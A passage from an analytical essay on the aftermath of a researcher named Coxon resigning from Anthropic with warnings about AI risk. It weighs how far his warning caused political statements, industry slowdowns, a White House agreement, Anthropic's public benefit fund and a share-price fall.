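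Axios could have made its report easier to judge, without exposing anyone, by saying how many sources had taken part in the tests, how many separate incidents they described, and whether it had seen any records. The outside evaluators now working with both companies could examine the same tests and publish what happened, so that nobody had to rely on the unnamed employees or their employers.

### What followed, and what Coxon caused

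Politicians reacted to Coxon at once. Lichtenberg reports that within about two days Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former Treasury minister in Britain had called for a treaty on superintelligence. Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. That month he and Casar introduced one that would suspend development until the government creates a federal regulator. Coxon clearly prompted the statements but probably not the bill, which Sanders had already been working on, though Coxon may have drawn more attention to it.

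*Musk pledges to give a share of his SpaceX company* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by KSAT, states that the executives' consensus on slowing down "came after" Coxon's warning. The order is correct, but the shift had begun earlier. Amodei had signed a letter in July asking the government to support a coordinated slowdown, and OpenAI had paused some of its training in August. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. Amodei gave other reasons for slowing down in his essay of 12 September. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published the essay and made it easier for Amodei's rivals to agree. Showing a larger effect would require drafts or messages revealing that Amodei changed his plans after 8 September.

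The White House agreement on internal controls and outside auditors followed at the end of September. It was voluntary, and The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) notes that Trump continued to oppose regulation and called anxieties about AI a "hoax". In October Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. An AP-NORC poll had just found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, so the company had reason to seek goodwill. But the fund's first stated commitment was $200 million to study the labour market, which was not what Coxon had complained about.

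Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price before the market opened on 24 November, the day Axios published its report. Here too, the dates prove little, and the report might have had nothing to do with the fall.

The replies from Hubinger and Marks are the effects most clearly traceable to Coxon, since both were answering him directly. Without his thread, the public might not have learned that Anthropic's head of alignment science thinks the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon has doubts about whether he did the right thing. He told the Stanford audience that nobody had convinced him he was having more impact outside Anthropic than he would have had by staying to do safety research.
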